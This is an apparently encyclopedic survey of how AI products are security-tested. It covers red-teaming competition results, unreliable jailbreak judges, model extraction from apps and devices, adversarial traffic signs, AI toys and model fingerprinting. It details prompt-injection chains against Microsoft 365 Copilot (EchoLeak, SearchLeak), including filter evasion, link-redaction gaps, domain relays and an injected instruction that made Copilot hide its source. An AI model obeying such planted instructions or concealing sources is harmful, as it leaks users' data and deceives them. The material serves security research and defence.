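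Dziemian and colleagues describe a successor from late 2025 that covered only indirect prompt injection. Its 41 scenarios included agents that write code and agents that operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it triggered the harmful action and the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds between January and August 2026. The newest figures, in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, are for a broader challenge in November.

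| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 | 4,508 |
| Models | 22 | 13 | 26 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 | 5.7 million |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 | 157,308 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

The tasks, contestants and models were all different, so the similar rates in the last row do not show that models have stopped improving. Comparing models within the same competition is more informative. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in late 2025, and from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in November 2026.

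In both earlier competitions, contestants broke every model at least once. In spring 2025, every model failed in every kind of task. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. These figures are higher than those in the table because a session can contain several attempts. In late 2025, contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that 10 to 100 queries were enough to make most models fail at nearly all the tasks, if the attacker already had a collection of attacks that had worked in the competition. The contestants needed about 29 attempts per success.

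A single model's scores can also vary widely with the attacks used, so a success rate means little without a description of them. Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of the attempts in the late 2025 competition, but on 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks. The 4.7% rate for single attempts mentioned earlier came from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

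Contestants in the late 2025 competition could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, information that real attackers often lack. But they had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over a longer conversation. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode turned off.

### Errors by automated judges

Nobody can read millions of replies, so the organisers leave most of the judging to software. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in late 2025, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In 34 scenarios, a language model scored the agent's final reply, for example on whether it concealed the attack.

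Language models make less reliable judges. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents an automated jailbreaking method, compared three of them with human reviewers on 300 conversations. It used the F1 score, which falls when a judge misses violations or raises false alarms. The best judge scored 86% and the other two 66% and 62%. The estimated false-positive rate *α* was about 12%, and the false-negative rate *β* about 15%. If the true success rate is *p*, such a judge will report:

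*p*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *p*)*α*

When half of all attacks succeed, the judge's errors nearly cancel out, and the measured success rate is 48.5%. When only 3% succeed, the measured rate is 14.2%, and about four-fifths of the apparent successes are false. *ATTCK-R* puts the error in its success rates at about 2.5 percentage points, but by the same calculation that is true only when the real rate is between roughly 35% and 54%. The more robust a model is, the more its measured failure rate depends on the judge's errors. The judge's score also guides the attacking model, so wrong scores can send the search in the wrong direction.

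Judges can miss real failures too. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. Adding harmless-looking text around a harmful reply changed the verdicts of general-purpose language models between 57% and 100% of the time. One sentence of refusal at the start was often enough to change the verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which changing the judges' prompt template shifted their resistance to manipulation by up to 40 percentage points.

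Gao recommends checking a sample of the judge's verdicts against human labels and correcting the reported success rate. The organisers of the spring 2025 competition let contestants appeal to human experts. Appeals help catch successes that the judge missed, but contestants have little reason to appeal when the judge wrongly gives them a point.

### Is query access enough for a rigorous audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough, mainly because a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot guarantee that none remains without further assumptions. Testers with the weights can also fine-tune the model, search with gradients and study its internal representations. Testers with only query access cannot examine the model and its filters separately.

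*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit. Testing a system's outputs shows how it behaves in practice, whatever is inside it. The two positions are compatible, since the paper also discusses when auditors need more access.

Since then, people with only query access have broken every model in two large competitions, identified attacks that work on models from different companies, and measured large differences between models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, recommends such competitions because human attackers adapt to each defence, while fixed tests go out of date. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that attacks written or guided by people were among the most effective against language models.

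These successes are evidence that query access is good at finding flaws, but they don't answer the objection about flaws that nobody has found. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. The jailbreaks prove that the first two models have a weakness, but the other two may have flaws that these attacks didn't find. Willison (2026) likewise notes that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still break an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts by the public.

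Gao's study of judges shows what deeper access can add. Adding harmless-looking text changed the verdict of one judge, a classifier trained specifically to recognise harmful replies, at most 6.7% of the time, so someone who could only query it might have called it robust. When Gao used its weights to construct attacks, 21 of 30 succeeded. Attackers without the weights could not have built those attacks directly, but they might obtain leaked weights or find an attack that transfers from another model.

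Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise: auditors could run their own analyses on the provider's servers but not copy the weights. They warn that such an interface could still return enough information to reconstruct the model, as happened on a small scale with OpenAI's log-probabilities and biases.

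## How are flaws found in products built on someone else's model?

Testers look for a path by which an attacker's text can make an AI product do something harmful. This resembles taint tracking, except that testers have to work out the path from outside the product.

People have found flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot in several well-documented ways. Copilot is an assistant that answers office workers' questions using their email, files and chats. Microsoft built it, but in 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

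### Connecting an entry to an exit

The tester first lists every place where someone other than the user can put text in front of the model. Microsoft (2025) names web pages, emails, shared documents and the data that tools return, and warns that images, audio and video could carry instructions too. Add-ons also belong on the list. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a malicious "Skill", an add-on for one of Microsoft's AI agents. The Skill read commands from an attacker's server and sent back any data the agent could reach.

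Next, the tester works out what the model can reach. Copilot can search the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, so an attacker who controls its instructions can use that user's access. The product's documentation may describe some of this access, and the assistant may reveal more. Researchers at the security company Varonis found a chain of Copilot flaws, called CoSnitch, by repeatedly asking Copilot about itself, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. A model can invent such answers, but a tester can check them by putting a made-up fact in one file or mailbox and asking about it.

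The exits are the routes by which the model's output leaves the product or causes an action. Images are a common exit. To display an image, the browser requests it from a web address, which can contain stolen data that the attacker then reads in the server's log. A link works the same way, but the user has to click it. A tool can send data out directly, for example by writing to a public code repository. Microsoft also counts covert channels as exits. If an attacker can observe whether the model called a tool, each choice reveals one bit, so twenty choices would be enough to reveal a six-digit security code. Output can also do damage without leaving the product if the application runs it as code or as a database query.

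Finally, the tester checks whether any entry leads to an exit. A product with six entries and five exits has 30 possible pairs, but testing each entry and exit separately takes only 11 simpler tests and can show which pairs are the most promising. To test an exit, the tester can ask the assistant to display an image from the tester's own server and see whether the server receives a request. To test an entry, the tester can send an email from one account to another with a harmless instruction, such as to end the answer with an unusual word, and then ask the assistant in the receiving account about the email. The promising pairs still need a full test with invented secrets, because a filter may allow the entry and the exit separately but block them together.

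A request in the server's log shows that an exit works, but the absence of one proves little, since the model's replies vary.

Willison (2025) calls the combination of private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and had already seen this kind of attack in a dozen products. Removing any one of the three would prevent the theft, but an office assistant that could not read email or private files would be of little use. Microsoft, like the NCSC, assumes that some injections will get through and tries to limit the damage. Where it can, it uses fixed rules that guarantee a particular attack will fail, rather than trained filters.

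### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found a way to steal data from Copilot by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

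Four defences stood in the way, all of them Microsoft's:

| Defence | Where it acted | What it was meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Before text reached the model | Emails and documents containing instructions for the model |
| Link redaction | On the model's answer | Links and images that could carry data to outside sites |
| Content security policy | In the user's browser | Images from domains that Microsoft had not approved |
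| Source references | In the answer the user saw | Answers whose origin the user could not check |

The injection filter was a classifier, a program trained to recognise malicious text. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were addressed to the employee, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia points out that examples of real injections are scarce, which makes such a filter hard to train.

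Copilot also had to retrieve the email when the employee asked a question. It retrieves passages that seem relevant, and a short email would match few questions. The researchers considered making many slightly garbled copies of the text, which a model could still read but retrieval software might match to different questions. They got promising results with one of OpenAI's text-matching models, but they didn't know which model Copilot used. Instead, they wrote a long email that repeated the instructions under headings about common office topics, such as leave and staff onboarding. Copilot then retrieved this email for a variety of questions.

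The instructions told the reader to take the most sensitive information available and put it in a web address. Copilot's link redaction should have removed that address from the answer. But Markdown, the formatting language Copilot used, has more than one way to write a link, and the redaction missed the less common ones. The researchers now had a working attack, but it required the employee to click the link.

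Images have the same alternative forms in Markdown, and a browser loads them automatically. This time the content security policy blocked the request, because the attacker's domain was not on Microsoft's list. The researchers therefore searched the approved domains for a service that would fetch any address it received. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Microsoft Teams had no such requirement. The browser sent its request to Teams, which was on the approved list, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data.

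Copilot would normally have listed the email among its sources. The email contained an instruction to the reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

The attack would have failed if OpenAI's GPT-4 had ignored the email's instructions. But Microsoft controlled the filter, the redaction, the list of domains and the Teams service, and could have stopped the attack at several points without changing the model. Two of the failed defences were fixed rules rather than trained filters, and their guarantees were limited. The redaction rule covered only some forms of link, and the policy controlled only where the browser sent its request.

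According to Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on June 11, and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack, but they expect that a stricter content security policy would stop the automatic leak. They also conclude in the text that keeping outside emails away from questions about internal matters would have defeated EchoLeak, but their table lists this defence as failing against the automatic leak. The text seems right, because without the email the model would never have received the instructions. The drawback is that Copilot would sometimes ignore a relevant message from a customer or supplier.

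### SearchLeak and later chains

A year later, Varonis found another chain in the same product. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address.

Copilot's search page takes the user's question from part of the web address, and it passed any text there to the model as a prompt. An attacker could therefore write a prompt into a link, and the employee would submit it by opening the link. Email titles can contain security codes, and in the demonstration Copilot looked up an email and put its title in the address of an image.

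Microsoft defended against images in Copilot's answers by wrapping each finished answer in a tag that made the browser treat it as plain text. But Copilot displayed each answer while the model was still generating it, so the browser requested the image before the wrapping took effect. Testers need to watch the browser's network traffic as well as the finished answer, because the defence appeared to work in the finished answer.

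The last obstacle was again the content security policy, and this time the relay was Bing. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it receives, so it passed the stolen title on to the attacker's server. Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025. Varonis advises security teams to check every approved domain for services that fetch user-supplied addresses.

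SearchLeak differs from EchoLeak in how the attack enters and how it gets past the output defence, but the data leaves in nearly the same way. Varonis considers each of SearchLeak's three weaknesses necessary for the attack. Two of them, the late filter and the relay, are types that web security researchers have known for years. The third, the injected question, gave an attacker a way to use them.

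The approved domain can also belong to a different company. Willison (2026) describes an attack on the email product Superhuman AI, which allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms is on that domain and stores the data it receives, so an email with injected instructions could make the assistant submit the contents of other emails to an attacker's form. Although Google owned the service that stored the data, Superhuman had chosen to trust the whole domain, and it issued a fix.

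Microsoft (2025) reports that it blocked data theft through images after the outside researcher Johann Rehberger found an example, and that it looks for variants of every flaw reported to it. Images were nevertheless used to steal data again in SearchLeak and in one of three zero-click attacks that Cato AI Labs, the new name for Aim Labs, disclosed in December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the other two sent data out through a link to a saved file and through code that Copilot ran. Copilot's documentation stated that its sandbox, the isolated environment for running code, blocked outbound traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft patched the three routes between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knew of no real-world attacks.

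An attack may not be limited to a single theft. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a malicious document that opened a two-way channel into an employee's Copilot session. After the employee asked Copilot about the document, the attacker could send prompts, read the replies and decide what to ask next.

### An early test of 36 applications

Case studies like these don't show how common such flaws are. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find out in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*. They tested 36 commercial products, including chatbots, writing assistants and coding tools. They had black-box access and acted as malicious users, so they tested only attacks entered through the user's own input.

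They first tried existing injection techniques on ten of the products, and the techniques worked, even partially, on only two. The attacks failed mainly because of how the applications were built, rather than because the models resisted them. Some applications treated the input as material to analyse rather than a question to answer. One rephrased everything the user typed, which removed the special characters that an attack relied on. Others required a particular format or timed out before the model had finished.

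Liu and colleagues then built HouYi, a tool that used a language model to infer an application's purpose from its ordinary replies. HouYi wrote an input in three parts: text that fitted the application's normal task, text that made this task seem finished, and the attacker's request. It then adjusted the input based on the application's reply. The researchers tried five kinds of request, such as revealing the system prompt or writing unrelated code, and ran each five times.

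HouYi succeeded at least once on 31 of the 36 products. On 27 of those 31, it succeeded on every run of every request that applied, so chance contributed little to the total. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including Notion, which had more than 20 million users. Of the five products that resisted, three used specialised models, one processed the model's output heavily, and one combined the model with text-to-speech.

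The attacks in these tests mostly harmed the vendors. A user could copy a product's system prompt or use the vendor's paid model for something else. Liu and colleagues estimated that the second abuse could cost Parea, a free prompt-writing tool, $259.20 a day. They did not test whether an outsider could steal another user's data, as in EchoLeak. The 86% success rate was also measured on the models and applications of 2023, so it is weak evidence about today's products.

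### Flaws that need the model

Some flaws in AI software don't depend on a model's behaviour. For example, a library for running models may execute malicious code hidden in a model file when someone loads the file. Ma and colleagues separate such cases from "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit only through the model's behaviour.

The researchers collected records for 230 open-source components covered by Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. Five security researchers independently examined each vulnerability. They found where the attacker's input entered, traced it through the model, tools and application code, and decided whether the attack needed the model. This is much the same procedure a tester uses to look for a path from entry to exit, except that the researchers had the code and the public reports. If the evidence was insufficient,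 they left the case out of the LLM-in-the-loop group.

The 41 flaws that needed the model fall into five groups according to what the software did with the model's output:

| Use of the model's output | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running it as code or an expression | 20 | Langroid evaluated an expression that the model had written |
| Running it as a database query | 7 | LlamaIndex ran a query that could create files |
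| Choosing a tool or its arguments | 7 | A flaw in the tool server mcp-markdownify-server |
| Displaying it | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT displayed HTML from the model without cleaning it |
| Parsing it or passing it to another function | 3 | A flaw in the part of vLLM that reads tool calls |

The databases rated 21 of the 41 as critical. This high share fits the kinds of exit involved, since an attacker who can run code may gain control of the whole machine.

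Ma and colleagues also had AI coding agents try to repair the flaws. Across 20 combinations of agent and model, the agents repaired an average of 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 36.6% of the 75 other flaws related to language models. In the LlamaIndex case, an agent blocked queries containing dangerous words, which also stopped harmless queries containing the word "attach". The developers' patch instead made the database reject the dangerous action. In the ChuanhuChatGPT case, an agent cleaned the output at one point in the code, but some messages reached the screen by another route. The developers cleaned everything at the final display step. As with SearchLeak, a check placed before the final step could be bypassed.

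The 41 cases are probably an undercount even for these components, because Ma and colleagues excluded uncertain ones.

### What the public records leave out

The official records for EchoLeak and SearchLeak contain almost nothing about how the flaws worked. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the EchoLeak record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw in one sentence as "AI command injection" that discloses information. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the record for SearchLeak, has nearly the same sentence without the word "AI". Both put the flaw in the standard category for command injection, and neither mentions the output defences that failed or the services that relayed the data.

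On a severity scale from 0 to 10, EchoLeak scores 9.3 and SearchLeak scores 6.5. SearchLeak would score 7.5 if it had not needed a click and its other ratings stayed the same, so the click accounts for only one point of the difference.

Shifat and colleagues found the same gap in GitHub's security advisories, which cover open-source packages. They had to read the documentation of all 133 packages to find out which advisories involved language models. They judged that 84 packages existed mainly to run or manage language models, 16 often supported such systems, and 33 had little to do with them, even though their advisories contained AI-related words.

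Two of the researchers then classified 100 randomly chosen advisories from the first two groups, using a list of ten risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Thirty-seven advisories received more than one label. The most common label was supply chain (44), which covers compromised or flawed dependencies. It was followed by excessive agency (20), which means giving a model too much power to act, and prompt injection (18).

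These labels often describe different points on one path. In one advisory, an attacker's prompt influenced the arguments the model gave to a tool, the software did not check them, and the tool ran them as a command. A record labeled only "command injection" leaves out the earlier steps. Of the 18 advisories labeled prompt injection, 13 also had a label for excessive agency or careless handling of the model's output, so in most of these cases the researchers could identify both the entry point and a weakness further along the path.

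The 18% figure is compatible with Ma and colleagues' result, in which only 1.4% of vulnerabilities needed the model. Ma and colleagues started from every recorded flaw in the 230 components, including many unrelated to language models, while Shifat and colleagues sampled only packages that run or support such models. The two groups also asked different questions, because an advisory could receive the prompt injection label without proof that the attack would fail if the model were absent.

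## What changes when the model is inside a phone, a car or another device?

A researcher who buys a device can open it, copy its storage and test it for weeks without reaching a rate limit, which no company would allow on its servers. If the model runs on the device, the weights must be stored there, and a tester who extracts them goes from black-box access to full access. But many AI devices send the user's words to a model on a provider's servers. Disconnecting the device from the internet is a quick first check. If it still gives new answers, at least one model probably runs on it.

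In a device, more parts sit between the input and the visible result. A camera or microphone turns sights or sounds into data, and firmware (the device's built-in software) may process the data before the model receives it. Control software then decides what to do with the model's output. A fault in any of these parts can cause a strange result. Repairs can be slow because the maker must update every device, and some rarely or never connect to the internet.

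### Extracting models from phone apps

An Android app is a package of files that anyone can copy from a phone and unpack. Any models in it are usually in its "assets" folder or raw resources, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025). Nearly half of the apps that contain deep-learning models use Google's TensorFlow Lite, so searching for a few known file types finds many of the models.

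*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes a study that searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Many apps contain no model and some contain several, so the ratio of these numbers, about 8%, is not a success rate. The study also found that more advanced techniques, such as recovering a model from the phone's memory, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

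*NeuroDeX* (2025) cites work by Sun and colleagues, who found that 41% of machine-learning apps did not protect their models at all. Among the apps that did, 66% of the models could still be extracted. Together, these figures suggest that an attacker could extract the model from about 80% of the apps.

Encrypting a model on a device gives it only limited protection, because the app must decrypt the model to use it. DeMistify, a tool that exploits this, finds the functions through which an app uses its model, then writes scripts that run the model through the app's own code, bypassing obstacles such as licence checks. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 top apps (83%). A tester who runs a model this way can send it unlimited queries in private, even without seeing the weights in readable form.

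Some developers compile the model into machine code, which leaves no separate model file to copy. REDLC, a tool described in the review, turns such code back into an ordinary neural network. It recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy, and attacks based on the recovered copies reduced the accuracy of the original models by 89% on average. With a readable copy, the tester can calculate gradients directly instead of estimating them from queries or borrowing them from another model. A company's own design might be harder to recover than these common ones.

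### The Cylance antivirus bypass

Researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber used a similar approach in 2019 on an antivirus product from Cylance. The product used a neural network on the customer's computer to judge whether a program was malicious. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that the researchers first turned on detailed logging and found that the product scored every file from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852.

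The model was encrypted, but the product's code included a function that loaded the model and returned a score. The researchers wrote a small program that called this function, so they could test any file without decrypting the model.

They then followed the scoring code to see what affected the result. The product converted each file into 7,000 numbers, which the network reduced to a single score. Many of the numbers depended on which pieces of text the file contained. Text was a promising target because an attacker can add it to the end of a program without changing what the program does.

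The researchers still had to find out which text would make the model rate a program as harmless. The product also had a short list of trusted and blocked families of programs, which could override the model's score. One of the trusted programs was a popular video game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added the game to the list after false alarms and had then retrained the model, which might have biased it towards the game's text. They added text from the game to Mimikatz, and the score rose from −852 to 999. The list led them to the weakness, which was in the model itself.

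Skylight Cyber reported that the method worked on all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported rate at about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests at 50%. The centre, which coordinates reports of security flaws, concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

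Cylance learned of the flaw on July 18, 2019, the day Skylight Cyber published it, and began sending out an automatic patch within three days. The company made three changes:

- It added checks to the code that reads files, so that the product could detect tampering and keep it from affecting the score.
- It strengthened the model to detect when certain features had too much weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

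The centre expected the patch to block the text that Skylight Cyber had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left room for similar attacks. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that its bypass still worked on the home edition. It could not check Cylance's statement that the business edition was fixed.

### Traffic signs and a car's memory

Many new cars use a camera and a model to recognize traffic signs and display them to the driver. Academic researchers have repeatedly used printed patterns or stickers to make such models miss a real sign or detect a fake one. Most of these researchers tested only academic models, so it was unclear whether the attacks would work on commercial cars.

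Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published hiding attacks on four commercial cars, which they did not identify in the results. Because they could not see the cars' software, they used attacks developed on other models. The average success rate across 30 test combinations was 6.67%, but on one car, a STOP sign could be hidden with 100% success.

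Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for the low average, which they call "spatial memorization". Once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past that location, even if the camera loses sight of it. An attack that hides the sign in most camera images can therefore still fail, because the car needs to recognise the sign only once. The patterns might also have failed to transfer to the cars' models.

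A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the car gets *n* independent looks at a sign as it approaches, and an attack hides the sign in each look with probability *q*. To keep the sign off the display, the attack has to succeed every time:

*P*(sign stays hidden) = *q*^*n*

If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each look, it hides the sign in all 30 looks only 4% of the time. Even at 99% per look, it would fail on about one approach in four.

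Memory has the opposite effect on a fake sign, which the car needs to recognise only once. If each look has probability *r* of producing the false sign, then:

*P*(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If each look were independent and had a 10% chance of producing the fake sign, the sign would appear at least once in 30 looks 96% of the time. A test on the bare model would rate the hiding attack at 90% and the fake sign at 10%, the opposite ranking from what the driver would experience. The real effect is smaller because camera images taken a moment apart are very similar. A car may also require several detections before it displays a sign.

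Wang and colleagues developed measures of attack success that account for the memory, and used them to re-evaluate earlier attacks. Some of their results contradicted claims in the original papers.

A later experiment fits the prediction about fake signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate for fake signs on two commercial cars, with ten runs per scenario. The testers cleared each car's memory between runs, which prevented a sign remembered from one run from counting as a success in the next. The attacks and cars differed from those in the earlier study, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

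Without the cars' code, Wang and colleagues could not prove that memory caused the low success rates, so they call it a potential major factor. They reported their findings to the manufacturers.

### Talking toys and their suppliers

Conversational toys usually depend on a remote model, so buying the toy does not give a tester the weights. The US consumer group PIRG bought four such toys in 2025. One, Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough to work. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the other three, including conversations of up to an hour.

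They looked for the supplier of each model in settings and documents rather than in the toys' answers:

| Toy | Evidence about the model | Where to find dangerous objects | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy | The web interface offered a choice of models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default | Gave locations for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed explicit sexual topics and introduced new ones |
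| Grok, a rocket from Curio | The privacy policy listed OpenAI and Perplexity AI among the companies that may receive a child's data | Gave a location for plastic bags | Still refused to discuss weapons |
| Miko 3, a robot from Miko | The website said a related toy used "GPT", and a Google case study implied that Gemini helped with safeguards | Gave locations for matches and plastic bags | Remembered little or nothing between prompts |

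The evidence is strongest for Kumma, because the testers could see and change the setting. A privacy policy shows which companies may receive data, but not which model answers a given question. The report concluded only that at least three of the toys seemed to rely partly on some version of ChatGPT.

The comparison suggests that the toy makers' own choices mattered. Curio's toy apparently used OpenAI's technology too, but it refused far more often than Kumma did. Miko 3 had a poor memory, which left fewer opportunities for a conversation to drift towards an unsuitable subject. Switching Kumma to a model from the French company Mistral did not solve its problems, as it then gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. The models probably contributed as well, since OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The testers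 could not separate the two causes because they did not know exactly which models the other toys used, and the toys' answers varied from one try to the next.

One failure was easier to trace because the robot, Miko 3, displays what it has heard on its screen. It sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a violent video game, and began talking about the game to a supposed five-year-old. The testers could see from the screen that the error came from speech recognition, before the chatbot had produced anything.

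Before publishing their report, Murray and colleagues asked OpenAI why companies could put its models in toys when OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use the models. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require companies to "keep minors safe", and said it provided tools for detecting harmful content and monitored for violations. After the report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating those policies (Michigan Public, 2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit, according to Futurism.

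Kumma was back on sale by December, but it became less clear which model it used. In March 2026, FoloToy still claimed to use OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said that FoloToy's access remained revoked, according to Futurism. PIRG found a similar problem with Alilo's plastic bunny. The company advertised the toy as using GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI was investigating whether Alilo used its API at all, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025).

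PIRG also tested how easily a toy company could get access to a model. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors. The testers then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear.

PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), FoloToy's Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. FoloToy may have added better safeguards, switched to a different model, or both, but no one can tell which from the toy's behaviour alone. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the 2025 tests, but its bunny again gave sexually explicit answers. A stuffed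 panda from GoLabs also gave sexually explicit answers and listed ten places to look for knives. The safeguards in both the bunny and the panda weakened as conversations went on.

Another toy had a flaw that a better language model would probably not fix. Ropet's robotic pet unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in "Minor Mode", which the company says prevents new photos.

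## How can a researcher identify the model behind a product?

A researcher who knows which model a product uses can test that model directly and compare its behaviour with the product's. The product's documentation may name the model, but the name can be wrong or out of date. For example, FoloToy still named GPT-5.1 as its toy's model while OpenAI said the toymaker had no access. The model name in an API's reply is also weak evidence, because whoever runs the API can put any name there.

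Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that answered this question incorrectly. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. A deployer can also write a false identity into the system prompt.

### Fingerprinting step by step

Fingerprinting identifies a model by its behavior rather than by its stated name. The researcher first chooses probe questions that get different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts and settings. "Who wrote Hamlet?" is a poor probe because nearly every model gives the same answer. A request for a poem is also poor, because one model may write a different poem each time.

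The researcher then sends the probes to the product and to some known models, repeating any probe whose answers vary, and measures how much the product's answers differ from each known model's. The same approach works for other hidden parts, such as the code that shrinks images before a model receives them.

Finally, the researcher needs a threshold for how close counts as a match. To set it, they measure the distances between batches of answers from the same model and between batches from different models. The two groups of distances usually overlap, so any threshold will produce some errors.

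### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are poor at choosing at random, and their biases differ. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, while GPT-4o's answers included 42, 37 and 57. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) used such biases to fingerprint 165 models available through OpenRouter.

Bruckner wrote ten short requests for things like a random number, a favourite colour or a coin flip, and put each into four languages to make 40 probes. Each model answered each probe 30 times, or 15 if the model was expensive. The survey collected 326,047 replies and cost $34.44.

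To compare two models, Bruckner used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If *P* and *Q* are the two models' distributions of answers to one probe, and *M* is their average:

*M* = (*P* + *Q*) / 2

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*(*M*) − [*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)] / 2

Here *H* is the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which measures how unpredictable the answers are. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. Suppose Model A always answers 42, and Model B answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half:

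| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answering 42 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Share answering 37 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Entropy | 0 | 1 | 0.811 |

The divergence is 0.811 − (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.311. Bruckner averaged the divergence over all the probes. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

Bruckner first tried to identify each model's family by finding the other model with the most similar answers. This gave the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for guessing, so a match is useful but unreliable evidence. It was correct for 90% of the GPT models but only 58% of the Claude and Llama models.

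Checking a claimed identity is easier. Lowering the threshold rejects more genuine models, and raising it accepts more impostors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common. It falls as the researcher uses more probes:

| Probes | Queries, at 15 per probe | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
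| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

### What the error rates allow a researcher to claim

With a 7.3% error rate, far fewer than 92.7% of accusations may be correct if most endpoints serve the right model. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 endpoints, of which 100 serve the wrong model. The test would flag about 93 of those 100, but also about 66 of the other 900, so about two in five flags would be false. A researcher who wants to accuse a company should use a stricter threshold, even though it will miss more substitutions.

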